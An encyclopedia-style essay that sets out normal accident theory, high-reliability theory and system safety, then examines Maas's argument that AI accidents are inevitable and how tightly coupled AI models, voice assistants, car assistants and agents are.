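# Normal accident theory, high-reliability theory and system safety applied to AI

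## Three theories of accidents in complex systems

Normal accident theory, high-reliability theory and system safety are theories of why large technical systems fail and what the people who run them can do about it. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He concluded that some kinds of system will eventually have serious accidents, however hard their operators try. Researchers at Berkeley developed high-reliability theory in the mid-1980s, partly in reply, to explain how certain organisations ran dangerous technology for years with hardly any accidents. System safety comes from engineering. Its best-known exponent, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and rules. Researchers have since applied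 these theories to AI because, as Williams and Yampolskiy argued in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), automated systems now interact with people and with each other in real time and no longer malfunction in isolation.

### Normal accident theory

The accident at Three Mile Island began when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but a maintenance crew had left two valves closed, so the water could not get through. With little to carry its heat away, the reactor's own coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to release the pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, so the operators thought it was shut while coolant drained out through it.

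In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, Perrow counts four failures in this accident. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could have dealt with any one of them alone. Together they produced correct but misleading readings. Pockets of steam made the system look too full of water, so the operators cut back the emergency injection of coolant, as they had learned in training. Over half of the core melted, and all of it might have if someone had not arrived about two hours into the accident and seen what was wrong.

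Perrow uses the term system accident, or normal accident, for one in which several failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way the designers had not foreseen. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and lead to harm through a sequence the designers did foresee. His 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*, opens with an everyday example of a system accident. Someone cracks the coffee pot, locks the car keys indoors, finds that the neighbour's car has a dead generator and that the buses are on strike, and so cannot get to an interview. Each mishap had a backup, and no single one explains the outcome.

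Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, though they are rare. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill among them, since designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes in all four. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, explains that system accidents are hard to prevent partly because failures can combine in so many ways. A standard method such as Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail and ranks them by seriousness, but it examines one component at a time. If each component can fail in one way, a plant with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures and about 166 million possible combinations of three.

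Perrow argues that a system's proneness to such accidents depends on its interactive complexity and its coupling. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. A breakdown halfway along an assembly line holds up the later steps but has no surprising effects elsewhere, so the line's interactions are linear. When a chemical plant uses the waste heat of one process to warm another, a fault in one can spread to the other, even though an operator may think of them as separate. Feedback loops and instruments that measure the process only indirectly also add to interactive complexity.

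Tight coupling means there is no slack between parts, so what happens in one quickly and directly affects the next. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and the only spare equipment or staff are those the designers provided. A university is loosely coupled because someone else can teach a class if the lecturer falls ill, and a dean can retract a mistaken decision.

Perrow plotted the two properties against each other in a chart with four cells. For each cell, the table gives one of his examples and the form of control that systems in that cell need, according to SINTEF's summary.

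| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: centralise | Nuclear power plant: centralise and decentralise |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: either will work | University: decentralise |

Nuclear plants are both tightly coupled and complex, which creates the dilemma at the centre of normal accident theory. Tightly coupled processes run fast and in a fixed order, so they need centralised control, with someone who can see the whole system giving immediate, coordinated orders. But complexity requires decentralised control, because small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for, and only the operators close to the equipment can work out what is happening and need the freedom to act on it. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to have both. He also found that designers and managers of risky systems usually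 erred towards centralisation.

If no form of organisation can make a technology safe enough, the remaining choice is whether and how to use it. In his 1984 book, Perrow weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost by doing without it. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict marine transport and recombinant DNA work, and tolerate chemical plants and aircraft while improving them. The later encyclopedia article offers less of a fixed list and more practical measures. Regulators could make operators pay the full cost of their accidents, or require smaller plants further from cities. They could also decouple parts of a system that don't need to be coupled. For example, there is no engineering reason to put spent fuel pools on top of a reactor.

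Perrow also came to think that catastrophes are harder to produce than accidents. After a toxic gas release from a chemical plant in Bhopal killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential for catastrophe. None caused a disaster on that scale, because the right wind, a nearby population or some other necessary condition was missing. Many computers also failed at the date change in 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had believed. He wrote that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, better than loose webs of systems with many alternative paths.

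### High-reliability theory

Perrow's dilemma holds only if an organisation cannot be centralised and decentralised at once. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley looked at organisations that seemed to be both. The organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group began with a one-day workshop aboard the aircraft carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. They then studied flight operations on the US Navy's nuclear carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. The carriers became the classic case. SINTEF quotes figures from La Porte and Paula Consolini that a six-month deployment typically saw over 10,000 arrested landings without an accident, and that two aircraft touched on the crowded deck about once in 7,000 moves.

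The carrier crews made many errors and caught them. Their tasks and skills overlapped, they worked within sight of each other, and a second person watched much of what the first did. This redundancy resembled the spares that engineers add to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Decisions followed rank in routine operation, but in an emergency or at peak load, whoever knew most about the problem made them, even if that person was junior.

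Weick argued in 1987 that culture can keep these local decisions consistent. People who have absorbed the same goals and the same stories about what goes wrong will act predictably without orders or detailed procedures. The organisation can then centralise its goals while decentralising its decisions. This is a direct reply to Perrow, though it addresses a somewhat different question, since he was writing about who gives the commands.

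Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five principles:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat small anomalies and near misses (events that could have caused a loss but did not) as evidence that something is wrong, and managers want to hear about them.
- Reluctance to simplify: people resist filing an odd event under a familiar heading. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the theory, gives the counterexample of the space shuttle *Columbia*, where senior managers dismissed a strike by insulating foam at launch because debris had hit shuttles many times before.
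- Sensitivity to operations: those in charge know what is happening on the floor and do not manage from a distance.
- Commitment to resilience: the organisation expects errors and keeps the people, skills and spare capacity to contain them.
- Deference to expertise: the decision goes to the person who understands the problem.

The accident record is more certain than the effect of these habits on it. Roberts concedes that most of this research selects on the dependent variable, meaning that it starts from organisations the researchers already believe to be reliable and looks for what they share. Without a matching set of organisations that had the same habits and failed, nobody can tell which habits made the reliable ones reliable. The original studies also covered subunits, such as an aircraft carrier's flight deck, and took little account of the decades these organisations had needed to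 reach the performance observed.

### System safety

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) begins with an accident in which no component failed, whereas Perrow and the Berkeley group both write as though accidents start with a failure. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and the movement produced a brief false signal in the sensors, which was normal for the legs. The onboard software, as its specification required, treated the signal as a sign of touchdown and shut off the descent engines, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs, software and engines all worked as designed, and the accident resulted from an interaction that the designers had overlooked.

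In system safety, a loss is an outcome that the people affected want to prevent, here the destruction of the spacecraft. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions, such as the engines being off while the lander is still well above the ground. Engineers turn each hazard into a safety constraint, a rule that the whole system must keep. Here, the constraint is that the engines must stay on until touchdown. Kroll, Smart and colleagues note in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that reasoning from hazards lets designers change the system so that a hazard cannot arise, or add controls that bring the system back to a normal state before anyone is hurt.

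On this view, accidents come from inadequate control. Leveson models them with STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on which she later built a method of hazard analysis. The analyst draws the system as a control structure, a hierarchy in which each level constrains the level below and receives feedback on whether the constraints hold. A company's management gives a project its safety policy, standards and resources, and the project sends back status reports, risk assessments and incident reports. Regulators and legislators are above the company, and operators and machines are below it. Control includes much more than orders, because shared values and working habits also constrain what people do.

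Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. Many accidents happen when that picture doesn't match the real state. The lander's software registered a landing that had not taken place. Leveson and colleagues pair this with the example of a health minister who receives no reports of trouble with a town's water, assumes it is clean and decides accordingly. The remedy in both cases is to find and repair the missing or incorrect feedback, since better parts would not help. Control structures also decay over the years, so analysts need to model both the structure as designed and the pressures that erode it.

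### The dispute among them

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the predictions of the first two theories. If high-reliability theory was right, leaders would put safety first, duplicated safeguards would make the system safer, and the organisation would learn from its mistakes. If Perrow was right, safety would compete with other goals, duplication would add complexity and tempt people into taking risks, and blame and secrecy would hinder learning. Sagan tested these predictions on US nuclear forces, which were a hard case for Perrow's theory because their public safety record was excellent.

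He found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives, many from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In a case from 1968, a safeguard created a danger of its own. The air force had been flying B-52 bombers over the early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland as a backup, so that a crew could report whether a break in contact with the base meant an attack. One of these bombers crashed near the base while carrying hydrogen bombs. An accidental explosion there could have looked like an attack.

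Sagan also found that lower-level units put military readiness before safety, despite official policy. SINTEF recounts that the strict discipline high-reliability theorists admired sometimes led to secrecy and cover-ups that protected an institution's reputation. These findings weaken the claim that such organisations put safety first and learn freely. They give less support to the claim that accidents are inevitable, because no accidental nuclear detonation followed. Leveson and colleagues remark that one can read the same close calls as luck or as proof of a robust defence.

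Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought Sagan had drawn the contrast too sharply. Perrow never proposed abandoning redundancy, and the Berkeley researchers never claimed that the organisations they studied could not fail. Shrivastava and colleagues went further in 2009 and argued that both camps had left out time. As Williams and Yampolskiy explain their reasoning, an accident that is certain to happen eventually may not matter in practice, because the system may close first. If the chance of a serious accident is one in a thousand each year, an accident is almost certain over 10,000 years, but the chance over a working life of 40 years is about 4 per cent. On this view, the important thing is how an organisation changes while it runs.

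At first, a system's procedures work, its people are well trained, and high-reliability theory describes it well. Its good record then makes people complacent. They find quicker ways to do things, and local practice slowly departs from the written rules, a process that Scott Snook called practical drift. The parts of the system are no longer closely coordinated, which does little harm on an ordinary day but matters when an emergency or a special mission demands close coordination. In Snook's account, which ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* summarises, each unit then expects the others to follow the written procedures while knowing that it seldom does so itself. The system has become tightly coupled again, its operators cannot follow what is happening, and a normal accident becomes possible. Snook studied a case in which American fighters shot down two US helicopters over northern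 Iraq, in clear weather and after more than 1,000 uneventful sorties.

The 2004 gas blow-out beneath the Snorre A oil platform in the North Sea supports the idea that complexity and coupling can change suddenly. According to SINTEF's analysis, the operation had looked only moderately complex to its planners. Once gas was rising through the sea, the crew needed main power to pump heavy mud into the well, but they had cut the power for fear that a spark would ignite the gas. The risk of a spark also prevented supply ships from bringing more mud. The crew regained control, and nobody was hurt.

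However, no accident can count against high-reliability theory if any high-reliability organisation that suffers a major accident is taken to have already drifted out of the category.

Leveson and colleagues reject the terms of the debate. They first treat Perrow's chart as a forecast and object that aircraft and nuclear weapons, which sit in its most dangerous cell, have very good safety records, while mining and manufacturing, which sit in safer cells, have killed a great many people. This objection is weaker than it looks because Perrow's theory concerns system accidents, and he attributes most mining deaths to component failures. The chemical plants that Leveson and colleagues cite as dangerous manufacturing are also among Perrow's examples of complex, tightly coupled systems.

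Their objection that Perrow classifies whole industries is stronger. Complexity and coupling are properties of particular designs, which engineers choose. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, with separate sectors, limited handovers and ample distance between aircraft. Perrow gives much the same account, which is hard to reconcile with judging any technology apart from its design. He also admitted in a footnote to his book that he might have inferred some systems' places on the chart from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. That would make part of his argument circular.

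They also object to Perrow's treatment of remedies. They agree with his finding that redundancy often works less well than expected. On *Challenger*, for example, a second rubber seal backed up the first, but the first seal's failure caused the second to fail too. But they argue that redundancy is among the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless connections or fit an interlock that cuts the power when someone opens a door, and several of these steps make the system simpler.

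Leveson and colleagues object that high-reliability theory's model organisations are special cases. La Porte and Consolini themselves described people who knew almost everything technical about their work and whose processes had been stable for years. Few organisations that compete on new products have such knowledge or stability. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can also postpone flying in bad weather with little consequence, so safety rarely conflicts with its mission. The two did conflict at NASA. Before the *Columbia* accident, managers gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station.

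Even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing, but only by sending the aircraft round again, which is almost always safe over an empty sea. Breaking off a landing is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Those pilots lacked a view of the whole system, which local expertise could not have given them.

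Leveson and colleagues argue that the risk of accidents in an industry depends on the design and on what its makers do not yet know, so accidents are not inherently normal or abnormal. Their evidence for their own approach comes mainly from analyses they carried out with it. In a model of NASA's programme to return to the Moon, an attempt to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because of rework, and greatly harmed safety. Managers found the result persuasive, but it came from a simulation, and the paper does not compare accident rates between organisations that use the method and those that do not.

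## The argument that AI accidents are inevitable

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (2018), Maas, a legal scholar at Copenhagen University, argued that AI systems meet Perrow's conditions for normal accidents and that regulators should therefore treat such accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability". He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as trading shares or recognising faces. He thought that people who pictured an AI accident as a factory robot mishap or a misbehaving chatbot would underestimate how often networks of opaque software fail and how far the damage spreads.

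His argument has four premises. AI systems are complex and opaque, they are tightly coupled and fast, the people who build and run them have aims besides safety, and competition makes all of this worse.

### The military studies behind it

Much of the argument came from work on weapons. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, applied Perrow's theory to nuclear arms for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He argued that complex, tightly coupled systems carry a significant risk that nobody can eliminate, and that control systems for nuclear weapons must be both complex and tightly coupled for deterrence to work. He added that outsiders struggle to estimate the chance of a detonation because nuclear-armed states disclose so little about their safety records.

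Maas's citation "Borrie 2014" refers to a later work, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which UNIDIR published under its own name. It extends the argument to weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. It already makes most of Maas's case, arguing that accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems, that machine learning hides interactions from operators, that safety competes with other objectives, and that redundancy can itself cause accidents.

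Maas's other main source was *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security. Scharre compared autonomous weapons with weapons that need a person to approve each attack. The damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and on how long it runs before someone corrects it. Complexity lengthens that time. The crew of Apollo 13 heard and felt an oxygen tank explode, yet they and ground control needed 17 minutes to trace the strange instrument readings to it. An autonomous weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type might have the same fault.

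Scharre wrote that accidents in such systems may be unlikely in any given period but become inevitable over a long enough time, and that designers often cannot predict how often they will occur. Maas repeated the claim that accidents are inevitable but left out the qualification about time.

### The four premises

Maas calls a system complex if it has many interlocking parts, "black-boxed" processing units, or feedback loops that operators can only infer. He argues that AI qualifies, partly because all software contains bugs, about 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines of code on the estimate he cites. Machine learning adds difficulties that UNIDIR had already listed: engineers could not formally prove how a trained network would behave, its behaviour could be partly random, and no simulation could cover every situation it would meet.

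He also argues that opacity hides near misses. When two aircraft pass too close, pilots and controllers recognise the event and can report it. For some AI applications, nobody knows what a near miss would look like. There may therefore be few warnings, and a good safety record may be a poor guide to the size of the eventual failure. If he is right, AI poses a problem for high-reliability theory, because the organisations it treats as models depend on noticing small anomalies.

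The second premise is that many AI systems are tightly coupled and fast, arguably more so than nuclear reactors. Maas means systems in large networks, such as internet-connected devices, or systems that compete in financial markets, in cyberspace or on the battlefield. A supervisor who can intervene only after such a system starts to act may be too late.

Maas warns that safeguards can make matters worse. Performance monitors, automatic shutdowns and tripwires add parts that can fail unnoticed or react in ways nobody planned. They can also encourage people to trust the system too much and take more risks. One of his examples is a US Patriot missile crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 after accepting the system's mistaken identification.

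But safeguards that cause some accidents may still prevent many more. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, and engineers add a monitor that prevents nine in ten of those accidents but creates new ones at a rate of 0.2 per cent a year. The total risk falls to 0.3 per cent a year, even though the monitor causes two thirds of the remaining accidents. An investigator who read only the accident reports could easily conclude that the monitor had made the system less safe.

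Maas's third premise concerns the competing goals of the people in charge. A developer facing a release deadline may find it inconvenient to report an anomaly that looks minor. Companies may keep quiet about incidents because the details could reveal how their systems work. Operators want automation for its speed, but they also need enough slack and local discretion to deal with errors, which is a form of Perrow's dilemma about control. Safety can also conflict with the purpose of the system. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who chooses radio silence to keep an attack secret, even though this means giving up the ability to monitor an autonomous weapon and shut it down. The premise would apply to almost any organisation with more than one goal, whether or not it uses AI.

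The fourth premise is that competition adds to the risk. Opponents hack each other's systems, feed them false data and force them to react faster. They can also exploit adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, sometimes invisibly to people, so that a neural network misreads them. Maas and Scharre both worry that, at the extreme, opposing systems could escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them, in a "flash war". They compare this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when a leading US share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. Scharre points out that war has no equivalent of the regulator who can halt trading on a stock market.

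Rivals also cannot trust each other's statements. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. Scharre notes that Moscow had a hotline to Washington, but a call would not have helped, because the United States would have denied an attack whether or not it had launched one. The officer on duty reported a malfunction because an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him.

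Maas argues that competition may also lead developers to release barely tested systems, even when they are nominally committed to safety.

### Two exceptions

Maas acknowledges that some AI systems are less prone to normal accidents. The first exception is systems whose decisions are carried out slowly by human institutions. He considers biased algorithms in criminal sentencing a serious problem, but courts and prisons take time to act on the software's recommendations. In principle, people can use that time to spot an error or test the results for bias, so a person in the process can be a fairly effective safeguard.

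The second exception covers fields such as healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, where everyone involved wants safe operation, so even rivals may share lessons. Maas says neither exception applies where systems compete directly, as in war.

The first exception depends on somebody using the extra time. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) cites an automated system in India that denied food rations to an applicant, who later starved. Officials would have had time to correct such a decision. But the case does not refute Maas, because a single wrong decision that leads directly to harm is closer to a component failure accident than to a normal accident. His exception concerns only normal accidents, and other kinds of harm can still be severe where it applies.

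The second exception is narrower than it appears, because the company that supplies the underlying model may be racing its competitors even when a hospital and its patients all want a safe product. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes intense commercial competition among the few companies that build the most advanced models, as well as rivalry between the United States and China. The same model can go to both a hospital and an army, so users' interest in safety does not remove the competitive pressure on the company that makes it.

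### Opacity and interactive complexity

Maas's definition combines interactive complexity, which in Perrow's sense concerns how parts affect each other, with opacity, which concerns what people can see and understand. But a system can have either without the other. For example, a spam filter may run on a neural network that nobody can interpret, but if it only sorts messages into two folders, its mistakes will have few surprising effects.

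The flash crash may have been the reverse case. Scharre reports that US regulators traced it to a program that sold a large block of shares in 20 minutes, when such a sale normally took hours, and to the way high-speed trading programs reacted. Other investigators later disputed this account. If it is broadly right, each program's owner could have fully understood its rules, and the damage would have come from how the programs interacted.

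Opacity still matters in Perrow's theory, since he counts invisible interactions among those that make a system complex. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators could not see that the relief valve was stuck open. But opacity hides interactions rather than creating them, so it does not make a system complex unless the system has interactions to hide.

Perrow's idea of a common-mode failure also changes meaning when applied to AI. A common-mode failure is one fault that disables several parts at once, as when the 2011 tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Maas writes that AI systems suffer from common-mode failures because it can be unclear whether an error began in a sensor, the training data or a virus, but that is a problem of diagnosis. The closest equivalent in AI would be a flaw in one model on which many products depend.

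Later writers have moved further from Perrow's two properties. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises Maas's causes as complexity and opaqueness, interaction speed, competing objectives and race dynamics. This list has speed in place of coupling.

Bianchi and colleagues support the claim that AI is complex by citing the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and counting them measures a model's size rather than how much its parts interact. A formula that adds up a million weighted inputs has a million parameters but no interactions, because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. Two thermostats in the same room, one running a heater and the other an air conditioner, have only two settings but can work against each other.

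The parameters of a neural network interact, since the effect of one depends on the values of many others. Whether this is the kind of complexity Perrow meant depends on what counts as a part. If the whole model is one component, a wrong answer is a component failure, and a normal accident requires something else to go wrong, in the sensors, in other software or among the people using the model. An analyst would then have to study the complexity of the system around the model, and the number of parameters would be irrelevant.

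UNIDIR supports its claim that machine-learning systems are tightly coupled by saying that many of them consist of a single, largely opaque network. But coupling is a relation between parts, so a single component cannot be tightly coupled to itself.

A good reply to this is that a large model combines many components into one. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of machine translation, which once used separate programs to label the parts of speech, choose words in the new language and give them the right endings. Engineers could check each program's output before it went to the next. Now one network does all of this. The tasks still depend on each other, but there is no longer a point between them where engineers can inspect the results or stop an error.

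This reply explains how a single network could behave like a complex system, and the checks are indeed lost, but it does not show that the total risk has gone up. Training all the steps together also fits them to each other, which can remove mismatches between parts that different teams designed separately. Such a mismatch, between the legs and the landing software, destroyed the Mars Polar Lander.

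Perrow's definition is also hard to apply inside a neural network. A normal accident combines several failures, and a part fails when it does not do what its designers intended. Nobody specifies what each internal part of a trained network should do, so it is unclear what would count as a part failing. Kroll and colleagues avoid this difficulty by calling a failure normal if it is one of the behaviours available to the system, which the designers would probably have removed had they foreseen it. No part needs to have failed, so a model's harmful answer to an unusual question fits this description well, but the description implies only that such an answer is possible.

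Chan's workshop paper *Loss of Control: "Normal Accidents" and AI Systems* (2021) adds a better reason to expect accidents. According to Bianchi and colleagues, Chan points out that models can perform poorly on data unlike their training data and cause harm in real use. Bianchi and colleagues build on this to describe AI systems as "incomplete", meaning that they work only up to a certain level of performance and often fail in a new setting.

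Frequent small failures matter because a normal accident needs several to coincide. If three independent parts each fail one time in 1,000, all three fail together one time in a billion. If each fails one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000, which is a million times as often. Engineers try to keep the failure rates of parts in an industrial plant close to the lower rate, but a model working on unfamiliar data may be close to the higher one. Chan's point therefore supports Maas's conclusion more directly than opacity does, because the rate of small failures affects how often accidents should happen.

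### "Inevitable" without a rate

Maas is inconsistent about how strong his conclusion is. He calls accidents inevitable, but he also says only that many AI systems will probably show "at least some propensity" to them. Elsewhere he finds it plausible that many are more accident-prone than nuclear power or aviation. He gives no accident rates.

Calling an accident "inevitable" is not very informative without a rate. If the chance of an accident is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For any constant *p* above zero, this approaches 1 as *n* grows, whether the system is an assembly line or a nuclear plant. The same formula gives the chance of at least one accident in a single year among *n* independent deployments, if each has a chance *p* of an accident that year.

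| Chance of an accident per deployment per year | One deployment over 70 years | 1,000 deployments in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | about 50 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | about 7 per cent | about 63 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | about 0.07 per cent | about 1 per cent |

In all three rows, an accident is inevitable in the long run. In the first row, a single system has an even chance of an accident within a human lifetime. In the last row, 1,000 systems together will probably run for a year without one.

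The right-hand column gives the best reason to take Maas's conclusion seriously. Anyone with the files can copy a model, whereas few organisations can build a nuclear reactor, and Bianchi and colleagues argue that this availability increases the risk. With many copies in use, even a very small chance of an accident per copy can add up to a large overall chance within a year.

However, the figure of 63 per cent assumes that the deployments fail independently, and copies of the same model may well fail together. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a software malfunction in 2007 that disabled the navigation, fuel subsystems and some of the communications of eight F-22 fighter aircraft as they crossed the international date line. Suppose that 1,000 deployments either all fail in a given year or all work, and that the yearly chance of failure is 0.1 per cent. The chance of any accident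 that year is then only 0.1 per cent, but an accident involves all 1,000 systems. The average is still one failure a year, the same as when deployments fail independently. Shared models can therefore make accidents rarer but much larger, which is the outcome Scharre feared with autonomous weapons.

The formula also assumes the yearly chance of an accident stays constant. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year as operators learn, the chance that an accident ever happens is just under 10 per cent, however long the system runs. Inevitability therefore depends on how well people learn, which makes Maas's claim about near misses the most important part of his argument. If opacity stops people from learning from close calls, the risk may not fall. Replacing models frequently could have the same effect, because experience with one version may not carry over to the next.

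Past disasters cannot supply the missing rate, because a list of accidents leaves out the similar systems that ran safely. UNIDIR's examples include Chernobyl, the two space shuttle losses and the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig, but Perrow did not count Chernobyl or *Challenger* as normal accidents. Barkett and colleagues describe catastrophic failure in Perrow's theory as a "structural inevitability", but they say their own historical cases establish how organisations drift towards failure, not how often that drift ends in failure.

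Even with good records, an accident rate depends on what the accidents are measured against. Scharre reports that two of the Patriot missile system's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 18 per cent, were mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft. But 60 batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory panel put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. Measured against those possible sightings, the system almost never failed. An AI developer could likewise count accidents per query, per user or per year and get very different impressions of the same product.

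A claim that accidents are inevitable is also impossible to refute if it gives no rate or deadline. If 1,000 independent deployments ran for a year without an accident, we could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only yearly rates above about 0.3 per cent per deployment. Someone who believed accidents were inevitable could reply that the trial was too short. The claim does not help a regulator choose between systems either. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that normal accidents happen in manual systems too, so the regulator needs to know whether automation makes them more or less frequent, and how much worse it makes them.

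Scharre's more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. People who run complex, tightly coupled systems in dangerous settings accept that some failures will eventually happen, so they should limit the damage a failure can do before someone regains control. That advice makes sense even when nobody can estimate the failure rate, if the worst accident would be bad enough. Maas's practical proposals, such as loosening the coupling around an AI system, likewise require only that accidents be likely or harmful enough to justify them.

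## How tightly coupled AI systems are

In 2018 Maas wrote that many AI applications are tightly coupled. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues applied the same theory and wrote that AI models are not tightly coupled yet but will become so. They disagree mostly because they count different things as the system.

### A model or a deployed system

Maas looks at whole systems of sensors, algorithms and human operators, often connected to a larger network. In this view, a share-trading program is tightly coupled because other programs react to its orders before anyone can step in. Bianchi and colleagues look at the model itself and call coupling loose because few systems feed one model's output into another. Both could be right about the same language model. The model is loosely coupled to anything that could cause harm when it runs on a website where people read its answers and decide for themselves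 what to do. Giving it access to a company's payment system makes it tightly coupled without changing the model itself.

The papers also define coupling differently. Maas follows Perrow in defining tight coupling as a lack of slack. Bianchi and colleagues define coupling as how much components are connected and depend on each other, which leaves out time. Suppose one program decides insurance claims and another prints the letters a week later. The second depends completely on the first, so the pair is tightly coupled under Bianchi and colleagues' definition. Perrow would call it loosely coupled because people have a week to find a mistake.

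Bianchi and colleagues consider systems larger than a single model. They point out that many language applications already chain several models together, and that some developers use one model's output as the reward signal for training another. They also describe voice assistants as tightly coupled to credit cards and outside apps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Without one, it makes little sense to ask how tightly coupled "AI" is.

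### Availability and incompleteness

Bianchi and colleagues place current AI on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, like a university, and expect future AI to be complex and tightly coupled, like a nuclear plant. They add two dimensions to the chart, the easy availability of models and their incompleteness, or limited reliability. They argue that whether people would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time depends on what happens the rest of the time.

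Availability and incompleteness differ from Perrow's two properties, which describe how failures combine. Availability raises the number of deployments, and incompleteness raises the chance that each one fails, but neither determines whether a failure will spread. A cheap smoke alarm that often fails is widely available and incomplete, but it is not prone to normal accidents. The paper's warning that a faster model makes more errors per hour at the same error rate is also about the number of failures rather than whether they spread.

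Availability and incompleteness both affect the structure of accidents once models are connected. Availability produces connections that no single designer has reviewed. For example, Amazon lets anyone with basic programming skills build apps for its voice assistant. Incompleteness matters because one model's mistake is often an unusual input for the next, and models are least reliable on unusual inputs. Suppose two models each fail once in 100 tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 tasks. If the second fails half the time when the first has failed, both fail together once in 200.

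### Voice assistants and cars

The first of Bianchi and colleagues' two cases is the voice assistant. Children had asked Amazon's Alexa for a song and received pornography, and others had used it to order toys without their parents' knowledge. In the song incident, Alexa guessed wrong about the request, and nothing intervened before the speaker played the result. In the toy incident, the assistant may have worked as designed, since it took an order and placed it. The order was tightly coupled to the credit card but only loosely coupled to any lasting harm, because parents can usually cancel an order or return a toy.

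In the second case, a conference panellist proposed combining a language model with a self-driving car so that passengers could talk to it. Bianchi and colleagues thought the result would meet Perrow's criteria for normal accidents. The model would need to connect to the brakes, steering and accelerator, and both technologies were incomplete. They suggested loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation.

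Companies have since built such cars, and have chosen how tightly to couple the assistant to the driving system. Waymo (2026) describes an assistant in its robotaxis, based on Google's Gemini model, that works separately from the driving system. Passengers can use it to ask the car to pull over, but it has no other control over movement or routing and receives no real-time driving data. Tesla has been moving towards tighter coupling. When it added the Grok assistant in July 2025, the assistant could not control any part of the car, but a year later Electrek reported that it could set the navigation, make calls, adjust the climate control and open the glovebox. In June 2026, according to Teslarati, Elon Musk said that drivers would be able to direct the car's self-driving software through Grok in about three months.

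Even that would not necessarily be tight coupling. If the driving software won't carry out "turn right here" when a cyclist is in the way, a misheard word leads to a wrong turn at worst, but if it turns without checking, the same error could cause a crash. The confirmation screen suits a change of destination but not an emergency stop, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres in two seconds.

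### Models that use tools and work in teams

By 2026 the claim that few systems connect models to anything else was out of date. Developers now sell language models as agents, in which software runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result and plans again. Its output is then an action on another system, and any remaining slack has to come from the surrounding software.

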